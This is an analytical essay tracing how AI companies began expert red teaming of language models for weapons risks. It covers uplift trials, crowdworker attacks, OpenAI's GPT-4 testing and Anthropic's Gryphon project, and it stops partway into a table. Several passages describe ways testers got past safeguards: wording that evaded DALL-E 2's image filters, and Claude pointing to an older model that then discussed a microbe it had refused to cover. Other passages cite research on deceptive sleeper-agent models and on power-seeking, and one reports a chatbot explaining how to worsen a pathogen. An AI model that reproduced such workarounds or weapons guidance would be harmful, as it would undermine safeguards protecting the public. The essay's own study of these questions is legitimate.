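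Real cases provide little evidence about whether chatbots help attackers. In August 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician and accused him of trying to extract a toxin for an attack. An investigator told The New York Times that the physician had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI replied that, according to public reports, he had looked for information that was already online. The case suggests that would-be attackers consult chatbots, but it doesn't show that he got further than he would have with an ordinary search engine.

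Amodei was roughly right that models would come close enough to warrant stronger safeguards. Models learned to supply expert knowledge in writing, but no published trial has shown that they can supply everything a person needs to make a weapon. Because he warned of a risk that would arise if safeguards were lacking, the absence of a catastrophe does not prove him wrong. For the same reason, the warning was hard to test from the start.

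### Why companies still hire expert testers

Trials have not replaced expert red teaming, partly because they are slow and expensive. OpenAI paid its experts $100 an hour, according to Walsh, and also needed secure premises, background checks and people to mark the answers. Repeating the trial for every new model would also teach a new group of people more about biological threats each time, a problem OpenAI considered when it chose its sample size.

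A trial, like Gryphon's fixed list of questions, can also miss dangers that its designers did not think of.

David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the American government on biological threats, believes he found such a danger in the summer of 2025. An AI company had hired him to test a chatbot before its release. One evening, he told The New York Times, it explained how to make a dangerous pathogen harder to treat and how to release it on public transport. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he said. He was so shaken that he went for a walk to clear his head. The company added some safeguards after his tests, but he considered them insufficient.

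Relman's account is strong evidence that expert testing can uncover something a fixed list would miss, but much weaker evidence of uplift. A confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the company, and the newspaper withheld the details for fear of inspiring an attack, so outsiders cannot check whether the plan would have worked or how much of it was already public. There is also no way to know whether the released model still gave such answers.

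Other scientists gave The New York Times more than a dozen conversations with chatbots, including some with publicly available models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to enable someone to cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said there was "an enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what a person would need to act. She added that Anthropic deliberately set its filters to refuse too much in biology. OpenAI said one of its examples did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to do harm. Google said its biologists had judged some of the conversations harmless and based on public information, and that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions.

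The companies defended themselves with the standard that critics had applied to their 2023 findings, that an alarming answer is not uplift. They are right, but they offered no trial of these particular conversations, so their reassurance also rests on expert judgement. Some independent experts who read the transcripts disagreed. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons specialist who once worked in a high-security American laboratory, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists plan an attack, because experienced people often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make the virus. A laboratory trial of novices would not detect that kind of help.

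Companies also learn from red teaming what to fix, which they can't learn from an average score. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, told The New York Times that the companies can't fix problems unless an expert warns them. His example was an agricultural threat that Claude refused to discuss after Anthropic changed its filters. When the newspaper's reporters asked about the same microbe, Claude refused but suggested switching to an earlier version, which then discussed it in detail. Sanderford said offering the older model was intentional, because older models were less likely to provide harmful information.

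## Could ordinary trust-and-safety work have led there by itself?

OpenAI and Anthropic had been looking for harmful uses of their models for years before they asked experts to test them for weapons risks. The weapons testing can be seen as the next round of this work. As the models became able to discuss more subjects, the companies had more to check, and eventually some of the checks needed a specialist.

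### Red teaming before GPT-4

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the largest version for nine months, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI and its academic partners studied in the meantime. A group at the Middlebury Institute, an American graduate school, trained copies of the model on extremist writing to see what propaganda they could produce. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's news stories. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and a version about a quarter of its size scored 6.07.

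OpenAI tested GPT-3 for a similar danger the following year. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann, Ryder and colleagues, 2020) reported that readers could tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones only about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Codex, a version of GPT-3 that writes computer code, raised different worries. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek, Jun and colleagues (2021) tested whether it would write malicious software and whether the code it gave ordinary programmers was secure. They judged that it did not yet make malware materially easier to create. Khlaaf, Mishkin, Achiam and colleagues (2022) then set out the method in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, which also compared the model's coding ability with people's. Hazard analysis comes from safety engineering,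 where engineers list the ways a system could do harm before deciding what to control.

According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), the work on GPT-3 and Codex laid the groundwork for bringing in outsiders. OpenAI first did so for DALL-E 2, which generates images from text. An article in the AI Incident Database reports that OpenAI invited 23 external researchers in February 2022. These specialists examined harms including bias, harassment, disinformation and copyright infringement. Their job was to find faults that OpenAI could fix. For example, they found a type of wording that got past the defences against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before releasing the model.

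For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic recruited 324 American crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, instead of specialists. It asked them to make a chatbot say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The crowdworkers chose their own topics and made 38,961 attempts. About 50 of them made roughly 80 per cent of these, or over 600 conversations each. Most received $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, equivalent to at least $15 an hour, while many of the GPT-4 experts received about $100 an hour.

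In the study, the crowdworkers rated the success of each of their attempts from 0 to 4, and reported succeeding about 35 per cent of the time. A separate model, trained on the crowdworkers' choices between pairs of answers, scored every answer for harmlessness. By that score, models became harder to attack as they got larger only if Anthropic had trained them with human feedback to be helpful and harmless.

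### Why a question about bombs needs a specialist

Most of the crowdworkers' attacks were about subjects that any adult can judge. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, the most common subjects were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and non-violent wrongdoing such as lying and cheating. Terrorism was among the rarer subjects.

Even so, people often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate conversations that the original crowdworker had also rated, and measured agreement with a statistic where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to yes or no.

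Some crowdworkers also asked for instructions for building a bomb or making an illegal drug. Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether these people understood enough about weapons or chemistry to judge the answers. They had also asked participants to rate how actionable the answers were, which is close to asking whether the answers would help anyone, but the ratings showed no clear pattern. They suggested, as one solution, asking outside organisations that specialise in a subject to red-team the models. Anthropic hired Gryphon Scientific to do this in biology the following year.

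This is the best evidence for continuity at Anthropic. The researchers had found a problem with marking, and hiring specialists was the obvious way to fix it, even without any fear of catastrophe. However, hiring specialists was one suggestion in a list of limitations, and the examples were bombs and drugs, not pandemics. The researchers also mentioned letting crowdworkers flag questions that needed an expert. A company that only wanted to mark difficult answers could have hired a chemist for an afternoon. It would not have needed the 150 hours and detailed threat models that Anthropic later reported.

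Trust and safety also had limited influence on the study. Ganguli and colleagues interviewed professionals from that field, mainly about how to protect workers from distressing material, and drew on the industry's moderation guidelines for some of their categories of harm. The field did not give them a way to judge whether an answer about weapons was useful.

In its statement to the British government, Anthropic listed the crowdworker study and its contract for national-security testing in the same paragraph. This shows that the company regarded both as red teaming. But it was answering a general question about red teaming and evaluations, so it had reason to list everything it had done.

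### What GPT-4's programme inherited

By the time OpenAI released GPT-4, its usage policies prohibited weapons development. To enforce that ban, the company had to be able to recognise weapons development, so content enforcement alone was a good reason to hire a chemist.

OpenAI recruited its chemist, Andrew White, in the same round and for the same programme as its other outside testers. Those whom Murgia interviewed included Paul Röttger, who studied the detection of online hate speech, Boru Gollo, a Kenyan lawyer who found the model's tone discriminatory, and Maarten Sap, a specialist in toxic language. Sap, who identifies as queer, tried to make GPT-4 talk him into conversion therapy, but it resisted. The outside experts came from a dozen fields, one of which was the trust-and-safety industry.

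The findings also came out in a single document, the system card, where the section on weapons comes between those on disinformation and privacy. Appearing in the same report as hate speech doesn't make the weapons work a form of moderation, because the card also covers whether GPT-4 could copy itself and whether releasing it would speed up a race between AI developers, and no content policy deals with either.

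OpenAI said it chose the subjects mainly because of "prior observed risks" in language models and other AI systems and growing user interest in particular areas, though it said there were other reasons. Both reasons fit most of the programme. Researchers had documented biased and toxic output for years, and people were already using language models for education, law and health advice.

Ordinary trust-and-safety concerns explain testing for weapons of mass destruction less well. OpenAI lists advice on planning attacks among the known risks of smaller models. For earlier risks, it also cites *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor, Rauh and colleagues, 2021). That paper groups weapons with cyberattacks as things that computer-written code might assist. But neither is an observed case of a language model helping with a nuclear or biological weapon, and growing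 interest from users would be an unusual reason to recruit specialists in nuclear risk.

OpenAI wanted to test new, poorly understood risks as well as familiar ones, and it acknowledged that its way of finding researchers probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies were already thinking about. Weapons could therefore get onto the list without any record of misuse, because somebody was thinking about them, though the stated criteria don't show who.

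Ahmad and colleagues describe in more detail how OpenAI chooses what to test. The company considers where early results suggest that a model will be more capable, where content policies have caused trouble before, how people are likely to use the model, and the wider context. After testing, staff check which findings an existing policy covers. For findings that no policy covers, they decide whether to write a new policy or change what they want the model to do.

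That procedure could lead a company from testing for hate speech to testing for weapons without anyone planning it. A tester finds something alarming that no rule covers, someone writes a rule, and the next round of testing checks that rule. Yet Ahmad and colleagues also write that red teaming is "not solely an exercise in aligning models with specific content policies". Some of their campaigns look for known violations, while others explore behaviour that no policy clearly covers. They recall that the priorities were natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour for GPT-4, and misleading images and bias for DALL-E 3.

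This is a first-hand account, since Ahmad led the GPT-4 programme. But she and her colleagues published it in November 2024, almost a year after OpenAI wrote a framework for dangerous capabilities, and they may have described the earlier work with that framework in mind. The system card of March 2023 lists fairness first among the experts' fields.

### Policy researchers and the trust-and-safety department

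The same few people appear throughout OpenAI's early work on misuse. Miles Brundage and Gretchen Krueger co-wrote the GPT-2 report, the Codex hazard analysis and the account of DALL-E 2's risks. Pamela Mishkin co-wrote the last two with them. Lama Ahmad co-wrote the DALL-E 2 account and then led the outside testing of GPT-4. This overlap is stronger evidence of continuity than any later description of how the programme grew.

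But they did not enforce the rules. Brundage was OpenAI's head of policy research. Dave Willner, who had helped write Facebook's early content rules, ran trust and safety at OpenAI until July 2023. His department would have used the results, since it had to detect and stop misuse after the release. It may also have influenced which subjects the experts tested.

Trust-and-safety staff decide whether a piece of content breaks a rule, while the policy researchers had been studying what people could do with a model's output since 2019, when they asked whether GPT-2's stories were believable. They later judged that Codex didn't make malware materially easier to create. That was already close to a judgement about uplift, although they ran no trial to measure it.

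OpenAI's own accounts describe gradual growth. *Red Teaming Network*, the company's call for outside testers, describes a progression from internal adversarial testing to work with external experts on possibly harmful capabilities. In a talk summarised in OpenAI's *Red Teaming AI Systems* (2024), Ahmad said that red teaming came from cybersecurity and became more important as tools such as ChatGPT reached more people. Cybersecurity is a plausible third source of the practice, alongside content moderation and policy research. Security testers have long tried to work out what an attacker could achieve, whether or not anyone has written a rule against it.

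Anthropic inherited some of the same tradition through Jack Clark and Amanda Askell, who co-wrote OpenAI's GPT-2 report, then moved to Anthropic and co-wrote its crowdworker study. The two companies therefore had a shared history when they turned to weapons experts within about six months of each other, and former colleagues may have drawn similar conclusions from their earlier work together.

### What other developers did

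If ordinary product safety work leads to weapons testing, other developers should also have begun such testing, ideally independently. Microsoft's case best supports this argument. The company learned of GPT-4 in October 2022 and wanted to build it into its products, beginning with the Bing search engine's chatbot. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), more than 20 of Microsoft's own specialists in law, policy, engineering, security and related fields explored the model before the company had added any safeguards. They also gave a small group of national-security experts access to the model and interviewed them about the risks.

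More than 50 Microsoft specialists later tested Bing Chat itself in weekly rounds, with its safeguards in place. They found risks that the tests of the underlying model had missed.

Microsoft had an ordinary commercial reason to test OpenAI's model, and it consulted security experts within months of seeing it. However, it was testing the model as OpenAI's partner, and OpenAI had started recruiting its own experts two months earlier, so Microsoft may have got the idea from OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum also does not say which national-security dangers the experts considered, so they may have worked on cyberattacks or propaganda instead of weapons of mass destruction.

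Meta is a better test of what trust-and-safety methods produce when applied to weapons, because it had spent years moderating Facebook and Instagram. In July 2023 it released Llama 2, a family of language models that people could download and run themselves. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin, Stone and colleagues, 2023) describes red teaming by more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, misinformation, law and civil rights. The fields listed in the paper do not include chemistry, biology or nuclear weapons.

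Meta did test whether the models could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It reported only that the findings were "marginal" and that it had dealt with them. Readers can't tell whether "marginal" means that the models contained little relevant information, that their answers added little to what was online, or that testers rarely got an answer.

Meta did publish the number of prompts per tester per hour that drew a forbidden answer. For the smallest model, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining. Like OpenAI's 82 per cent figure, it measures rule violations, not uplift.

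Meta's example therefore supports part of the continuity argument, that a company with conventional methods can add weapons to its list and treat them like any other item. But Llama 2 came out four months after OpenAI published its weapons findings, so Meta may have added the subject because OpenAI had. Meta's published account also contains no comparison with a search engine, even though the company was about to release models that it could not recall.

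Google was slower to describe any weapons testing. In October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum collected examples of red teaming from its members. Google DeepMind's example was an experiment with Gopher, an earlier chatbot. One language model wrote about 500,000 questions intended to provoke offensive replies from another, and a program scored the results. The experiment tested for offensive language, leaked data, inappropriate contact details and bias against groups. OpenAI's and Anthropic's examples in the same document both involved experts on biological risk.

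A company may have done more than its chosen example shows. But Google's *PaLM 2 Technical Report* (May 2023) also concentrated on toxic language, bias and memorised training data. Google's *Gemini* report (December 2023) mentioned tests for dangerous capabilities, including potential biohazards, but gave no results. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both publicised their own work.

None of these developers published an uplift trial before the frameworks of late 2023. The sequence is also little evidence that ordinary product safety work leads to weapons testing on its own, because the companies weren't working in isolation. OpenAI and Anthropic shared former staff, Microsoft was working with OpenAI's model, and Meta and Google described their tests only after OpenAI had published its findings. Moderation experience doesn't seem to explain the testing either, since Meta had far more of it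 than OpenAI or Anthropic but published less about weapons.

### Search engines and missing refusals

Content rules can explain why OpenAI hired a chemist to judge answers, but not why its testers compared GPT-4 with a search engine. A forbidden answer breaks the rules even if the same information is on the web, so a moderator doesn't need the comparison. Content rules also don't seem to require testing a model without refusals, because customers will use the version with refusals.

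The search comparison looks less unusual alongside the rest of the system card. OpenAI also had cybersecurity experts test whether GPT-4 improved on existing tools for tricking people into giving up information. GPT-4 was not a ready-made upgrade because it struggled with factual tasks such as listing targets, but it could write realistic messages when given background about a victim. The card also cites research that found GPT-3's political appeals nearly as persuasive as people's.

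Researchers had already made comparisons like these for cyberattacks and propaganda, so OpenAI's staff did not need to invent one for weapons. This supports the view that the weapons testing grew out of policy research, but not that it grew out of content moderation.

Ahmad and colleagues' list of questions for testers reflects both ways of thinking. Testers check whether the model refuses when the subject is violence or self-harm, but for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats they assess how far it changes what people can do, for example by making the work faster or reducing the expertise it requires. The question about ordinary software writing has almost the same wording as the one about these threats, so asking about capabilities was apparently a general habit by 2024, not one reserved for catastrophic risks. The list does not show that OpenAI already worked this way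 in 2022.

The missing refusals have an even simpler explanation. OpenAI gave outsiders early versions of GPT-4 because it was still developing the safeguards. Testing a model before the safeguards exist also helps developers decide which ones to build. Anthropic's crowdworkers had already made about 5,150 attacks on models with no safety measures, and those models served as a baseline for measuring how much the measures helped.

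In the 2022 testing of GPT-4, even staff with no interest in catastrophes would have given the experts an unfinished model. A test without refusals therefore does not by itself indicate that a company is trying to measure the greatest danger a model could pose. Stronger evidence would be a decision to remove refusals that a model already had, or to use a special version without them, as OpenAI did in its later uplift trial.

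Gryphon's work for Anthropic is harder to explain as ordinary product safety. The biosecurity experts compared current models with stand-ins for older ones and tried to judge how dangerous later generations would become. A company doesn't need to do either to decide whether its current chatbot is fit for sale. Anthropic's warning about the next two to three years concerned models that nobody had built yet, which had produced no content to moderate.

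Policy researchers were more used to looking ahead than trust-and-safety teams were. OpenAI had held back GPT-2 partly to prepare for more capable successors. But to the extent that the continuity argument relies on policy research, it doesn't show that trust-and-safety work could have led to expert weapons testing by itself.

### Would product risk have required the same tests?

A defender of the continuity argument can reply that commercial pressure would eventually have produced both kinds of test. Suppose someone used a chatbot while preparing an attack, and the victims sued its maker. An important question would be whether the chatbot had made a difference. The company would want to show that the attacker could easily have found the same information elsewhere, which would require a baseline.

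Companies already use this defence in public, as OpenAI did in the case of the Indian physician accused of extracting a toxin. A company that expects to use it has a reason to collect supporting evidence beforehand.

Product safety also gives companies a reason to test models without refusals. Users regularly get around refusals, so a responsible company would want to know how bad the result could be. If the model can guide someone through a dangerous procedure, the company needs other protections as well. If it can't provide anything useful, a failed refusal is embarrassing but not dangerous.

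This reply is reasonable, but legal risk can also discourage testing. If a company tests for uplift and finds some, it has created evidence that it knew about the danger. Without that evidence, it could more easily claim to be surprised, although a court might decide that it should have tested. Ganguli and colleagues similarly wrote that most organisations have strong incentives not to share their red-teaming results, because they may reveal embarrassing or sensitive details about their systems.

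Liability is also a weak incentive when the possible damage is much greater than the company's value. Imagine a company worth $30 billion whose model might contribute to a catastrophe costing $3 trillion. A $1 million test would reduce the chance of that catastrophe by one in a million. The expected benefit to society is:

*$3 trillion × 1/1,000,000 = $3 million*

The test is worth its price to society. But the company can't lose more than it has, so the expected benefit to its owners is at most:

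*$30 billion × 1/1,000,000 = $30,000*

An owner who cared only about money would not pay for the testing. The figures are invented, and a real company might also test to reassure customers, insurers or governments. The calculation shows only that fear of being sued gives too little reason to prepare for the worst cases, the cases that the weapons testing addressed.

Trust-and-safety departments don't always set priorities by revenue or the number of complaints. Social media companies give child abuse and terrorism high priority even though they make up a small share of posts. AI companies could have added weapons for the same reason, as a rare problem too serious to ignore. But the social media companies were responding to crimes already happening on their services.

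The timing is therefore the hardest part to explain this way. OpenAI began recruiting experts in August 2022, three months before it launched ChatGPT. It had already been selling access to GPT-3 for two years, so it did have customers and products to protect. But OpenAI cited no incident involving weapons of mass destruction in its stated criteria. Product risk and liability could have led a cautious company to test for weapons risks eventually, but most likely after a public scare or a lawsuit, and OpenAI started before either had happened.

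## What part did staff worried about catastrophic risk play?

Some people at OpenAI and Anthropic feared that AI could eventually kill enormous numbers of people, because someone misused it or because nobody could control it. Some of them had ties to the AI safety movement, a network of researchers, non-profits and donors who had warned of these dangers for years. Their fears could explain choices that trust-and-safety work does not, such as OpenAI recruiting specialists in nuclear risk without citing any incident, and Anthropic's experts trying to judge models that did not exist yet.

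Staff worried about catastrophic risk could have proposed the weapons tests, shaped their design, or made them happen sooner. These are separate claims, because someone can run a test without having suggested it, or improve the design of a test that would have happened anyway.

### How Anthropic's Frontier Red Team began

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests Claude for risks to national security. Logan Graham (2025), who leads it, gave November 2022 as his starting date in a CV for the US House of Representatives. *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Graham helped found the team that year. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, began working with language model developers in February 2023, so Anthropic seems to have had someone in charge of this kind of testing before it hired Gryphon.

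Casagrande wrote that Anthropic "originally approached" Gryphon. He told Semafor that the models were "a lot more capable than I thought they would be" in science. He sounds like someone who became alarmed through the project, rather than someone who had been pressing AI companies to act.

The dates are uncertain, because people often give their current job title for their whole time at a company, and in July 2023 Anthropic was still "building up" its team and advertising for researchers. In November 2022 Graham may have been almost the only member, with the work still at the planning stage. But if he did start that month, he had almost certainly accepted the job before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November, so ChatGPT's sudden fame can't explain why Anthropic hired him, though it may have made the work more urgent.

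Graham came from government, where he had advised the British prime minister for two years, until July 2022, and overseen strategies that included one on biosecurity and one on AI in defence. Before that, he had worked on a machine learning and biology project at X, Google's research lab. Anthropic may have begun with biology partly because the person in charge already knew something about it, though neither he nor the company gives that reason.

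He was also already connected to OpenAI's policy researchers. In 2020 he and Miles Brundage, with many others, co-wrote *Toward trustworthy AI development*, which proposed ways for developers to let outsiders check their claims. OpenAI used that paper's definition of red teaming in the GPT-4 system card. People in this small circle had been recommending red teaming for at least two years before either company brought in weapons experts. However, the paper was about trust in developers generally, and catastrophe was only one of the reasons for wanting that trust.

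Graham told Goldman that he was "AGI-pilled", which he defined as believing that models will just keep getting better. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He thought that people who chose to join his team probably held this belief more strongly than most. The belief gives someone a reason to test a model for dangers it doesn't yet pose, though it isn't the same as fearing a catastrophe.

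In 2025 the team was part of Anthropic's policy organisation, led by Jack Clark, who told Goldman that putting it there was a "very intentional decision". The group that improves how Claude refuses requests, including those about self-harm, reported to the company's technical leadership instead. By then Anthropic had separated its weapons testing from the work most like trust and safety. Goldman does not date Clark's decision, so the arrangement may not have existed when Gryphon started.

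This is good circumstantial evidence that Anthropic's own people proposed the biology project, but it does not show who suggested it first. Graham says on his CV that he designed and built "the first system" for testing whether advanced models present national security risks, but people use CVs to claim credit, and someone had to decide to hire him. Clark, Dario Amodei or somebody else may have made that decision.

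### What Anthropic wanted from the biology project

Anthropic called the biology work a "test project" and wanted a "repeatable way" to test models in many areas. It would not have needed a general method just to stop its chatbot from giving dangerous answers about biology.

Anthropic also expected the method to help with longer-term risks, and gave deception as its example. A deceptive model would mislead its developers about what it was doing or would do after release, a central fear of the AI safety movement. Customers were unlikely to report such deception, and no content policy covered it. Anthropic hoped that looking for dangerous abilities would teach it about alignment and about "warning shots", smaller incidents that reveal a danger before it causes a disaster.

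Other research by the people doing the work gives this some support. Graham, who headed the team that tested for weapons risks, is a co-author of *Sleeper agents* (2024), for which researchers trained models to behave deceptively and found that the behaviour could survive safety training. He was therefore involved in research on deception within about six months of Anthropic's post, though he was one of dozens of authors and his part may have been small.

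Graham said two questions guide his team: what a model could do if someone wanted to cause harm, and what AI will be able to do next year that it can't do now. Gryphon tried to answer the second question directly by comparing current models with stand-ins for older ones. This comparison is the strongest evidence that staff with long-term worries shaped the design, because it shows what the testers did and doesn't rely only on Anthropic's later description.

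The description itself is less reliable because Anthropic published it at the end of the project, five days after joining other companies in making safety commitments at the White House, and used the same post to recruit. Anthropic could have begun the work out of curiosity about biology and called it a "test project" only afterwards. But curiosity alone probably would not have led it to prepare threat models and a reusable list of questions.

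The timing also makes the project look more like research than a safety check on a product. Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023, about a month after Gryphon's work began, and the testing continued until July. Worried staff presumably either didn't ask to make the release conditional on the testing or asked without success.

### Reasons the company gave later

Anthropic has since given more commercial reasons for the team's work. Its *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) says that the work "helps us move faster, not slower". Anthropic argued that a developer that prepares tests in advance, and decides which results would require stronger security, can build more capable models quickly and still be confident that it is acting responsibly. Many people in the AI safety movement want development to slow down and would regard this as a poor reason for testing.

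Outside specialists saw further benefits for the company. Wendy Anderson, a defence technology executive who used to work at the Department of Defense, told Goldman that companies that make safety central to their strategy help shape the rules and gain access to the most valuable government work. Jen Weedon of Columbia University thought placing the team under policy probably gave Anthropic influence in Washington. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has accused Amodei of using safety fears to get rules that would hurt Anthropic's competitors. Amodei called this "an outrageous lie".

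Clark acknowledged a commercial interest. He expected the team's work to lead eventually to a much larger market for AI, but said the work's main purpose was to learn about safety.

These benefits were easier to see in September 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion, than in early 2023, when it had yet to open Claude to the public, so they are weak evidence about why the work began. But Anthropic's founders had presented it as a company that put safety first, and they could have foreseen that well-known weapons tests would help its reputation. People can also have both motives. Staff who feared a catastrophe still had to persuade colleagues to pay for experts, and the argument that testing would let the company move faster could persuade colleagues who didn't share that fear.

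The team's work has also changed, so recent accounts are an unreliable guide to what it did in its first year. When Anthropic moved the team into a new research unit in March 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) described the team as responsible for studying cybersecurity risks and did not list biology as part of its job.

### Who was behind the weapons tests at OpenAI?

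OpenAI's public documents do not name the person who proposed testing GPT-4 for weapons risks. The closest evidence is in the technical report's credits, which list only Sarah Shoker under red teaming for non-proliferation, international humanitarian law (the laws of war) and national security. The credits record who did the work, so they don't show whether she proposed it or a manager assigned it to her.

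Her brief came from a tradition much older than the AI safety movement. Since the early Cold War, arms control specialists have tried to stop weapons from spreading through treaties, inspections and export controls. The card's section on weapons uses their vocabulary, discussing export restrictions and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists thought this might be the first time a Silicon Valley company had cited NATO's definition of proliferation when announcing a product.

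OpenAI's choice of weapons also suggests the influence of arms control. It tested for nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, the standard list in that field. Someone mainly afraid of human extinction would probably have started with engineered pandemics, much as Anthropic started with biology. They would have had little reason to include radiological devices, which could contaminate part of a city but not threaten humanity. OpenAI did not explain why it included each type of weapon, so this is an inference from the list.

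But the two traditions overlapped in Shoker's job. Her profile for Lawfare describes her team as studying how AGI would affect international security, which is not a traditional subject in arms control. The GPT-4 credits also list her as one of four people who worked on forecasting whether the model's release would speed up AI development. Another was Daniel Kokotajlo, who was deeply worried about catastrophe and resigned in 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to handle AGI responsibly. The credits don't show whether either of them influenced the other's view of weapons.

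### Tests for risks that no customer had reported

Two other parts of the GPT-4 project are hard to explain without the influence of staff who worried about advanced AI. One was the Alignment Research Center's test of whether GPT-4 could sustain itself without people. OpenAI counted it as part of its "expert red teaming efforts", which also included the weapons specialists. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had founded the centre.

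The card gives a theoretical reason for running this test. A capable system will usually achieve its goals better, whatever they are, if it has more money and computing power and is not shut down. It could therefore seek power even if nobody gave it that goal. People in the AI safety movement had developed this argument over many years. OpenAI called the risk speculative, so it was not responding to anything that had happened to its customers.

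The company also hired forecasters with good records in prediction competitions. It worried that releasing GPT-4 would start a race between developers, which could lower safety standards and make powerful AI arrive sooner. The forecasters estimated how changes to the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the release would affect this risk. They predicted that delaying the release by another six months and announcing GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3 would each reduce it.

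OpenAI wrote that it spent six months on safety work before the launch partly because it was concerned about a race. This is the card's clearest connection between worry about the future of AI and the testing as a whole. It suggests that the concern helped give time to the outside experts, including those who tested for weapons risks. But the card does not report that OpenAI accepted the further six-month delay, and the company released the model about seven months after training ended. The worried staff could get a question studied, but they did not control what the company did with the answer.

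None of this shows that they asked for the weapons tests. Someone could fear that a model might seek power for itself, yet think that stopping a person from using it to make a chemical weapon is a job for the police. Many people in the AI safety movement also worry about engineered pandemics, which makes it more plausible that they supported the work on biology. That worry does much less to explain the nuclear and chemical testing.

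OpenAI came close to admitting that its own concerns had influenced the programme when it wrote that its recruiting probably favoured risks "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". This is a general warning about the choice of experts and does not mention weapons or catastrophe. If staff were thinking about weapons, they would naturally have looked for people who could test for them, but the warning would apply equally to bias or misinformation, which academics had studied for years.

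Nathan Labenz said on 80,000 Hours that testers had little guidance and that staff would not say what could stop a release. His account is evidence that staff worried about catastrophic risk did not run the whole programme, since they would presumably have supervised the testers more closely and defined what would stop a release. But Labenz could not see everything that happened inside OpenAI, and the weapons specialists may have been better supervised.

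### What the testers themselves believed

The GPT-4 testers took part for different reasons. Lauren Kahn, who said she was always telling people, "We're not at Terminator," valued the exercise mainly as a conversation between policymakers and technologists.

The accounts cited here do not describe Heather Frase, Roya Pakzad or Paul Röttger as part of a movement to prevent human extinction. Frase tested how GPT-4 could help criminals. According to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where she worked, she wanted a public register of incidents involving language models, like those for consumer fraud. The Financial Times describes Pakzad, who tested for bias, as a researcher on technology and human rights. Röttger worked on harmful content. In *The risk surface is massive* (Smith, 2023), he explained that the risks were hard to predict because people could use the models in so many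 ways.

Others were closer to that movement. The testers OpenAI thanked include Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, and two of his regular co-authors, Steven Basart and Mantas Mazeika. But they also include Dan Kaszeta, a specialist in chemical weapons defence who fits the arms control tradition much better. OpenAI does not report which of the four, if any, worked on the weapons section.

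The testers' beliefs are poor evidence of why OpenAI hired them. A manager worried about bioterrorism would still want a virologist to check the answers, and few virologists belonged to the AI safety movement. For example, the Gryphon staff who worked on Anthropic's project were biosecurity specialists whose careers had little to do with AI, yet the evidence that Anthropic's own staff started that project is stronger than any comparable evidence about OpenAI.

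### Did worried staff make the testing happen sooner?

GPT-4's training schedule explains much of the timing of OpenAI's expert testing. The company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month it finished training the model. Ahmad and colleagues recall that it had already used outside experts for DALL-E 2. Some kind of expert testing would therefore probably have started that month even without staff worried about catastrophic risk. Those staff could have influenced whether the first round included weapons, but even that is uncertain, because OpenAI gives August as the start of recruitment in general and doesn't say when the weapons specialists joined.

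Publication dates allow a rough comparison with other developers. Meta described weapons tests in July 2023, four months after OpenAI, and Google mentioned tests for potential biohazards that December, nine months after OpenAI. OpenAI started recruiting in August 2022, but counting from then would be misleading because neither Meta nor Google has published its own starting date. OpenAI's true lead may have been longer, because either company might have waited had OpenAI not published first, or shorter, if Meta or Google had been testing for some time without announcing it.

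Google's example also weakens the argument that worried staff were enough to make a company test for weapons early. Google DeepMind had employed AI safety researchers for years, and some of them shared the fears of their counterparts at OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google was not among the first to publish results. The companies may have differed in how much influence these researchers had, or in how soon each planned to release a powerful chatbot.

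Gryphon started work for Anthropic about three months after Graham joined the company. That was fast, given that Anthropic had to choose a subject, find a contractor and arrange secure access to an unreleased model. The speed suggests that having a person responsible for the work helped, although the launches of ChatGPT and Claude also created pressure at the time.

People worried about catastrophic risk ran Anthropic, so it is hard to imagine what the company would have done without them. Its founders, including Amodei and Clark, had left OpenAI to start a developer that would put more emphasis on safety, and employees did not have to persuade reluctant managers to test for weapons risks. At OpenAI, people with the same fears worked alongside arms control specialists, content moderators and product managers, any of whom might have put weapons on the list. A dated proposal or an email from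 before August 2022 could show who did.

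## What part did scientists, governments and the public play?

Outside pressure is easier to date than the worries of a company's staff, because scientists publish papers and governments announce decisions. The dates can't prove that an outside event caused the weapons testing, but they can rule out events that came after it began.

| Date | Event | Could it have started OpenAI's weapons testing? | Could it have started Anthropic's? |
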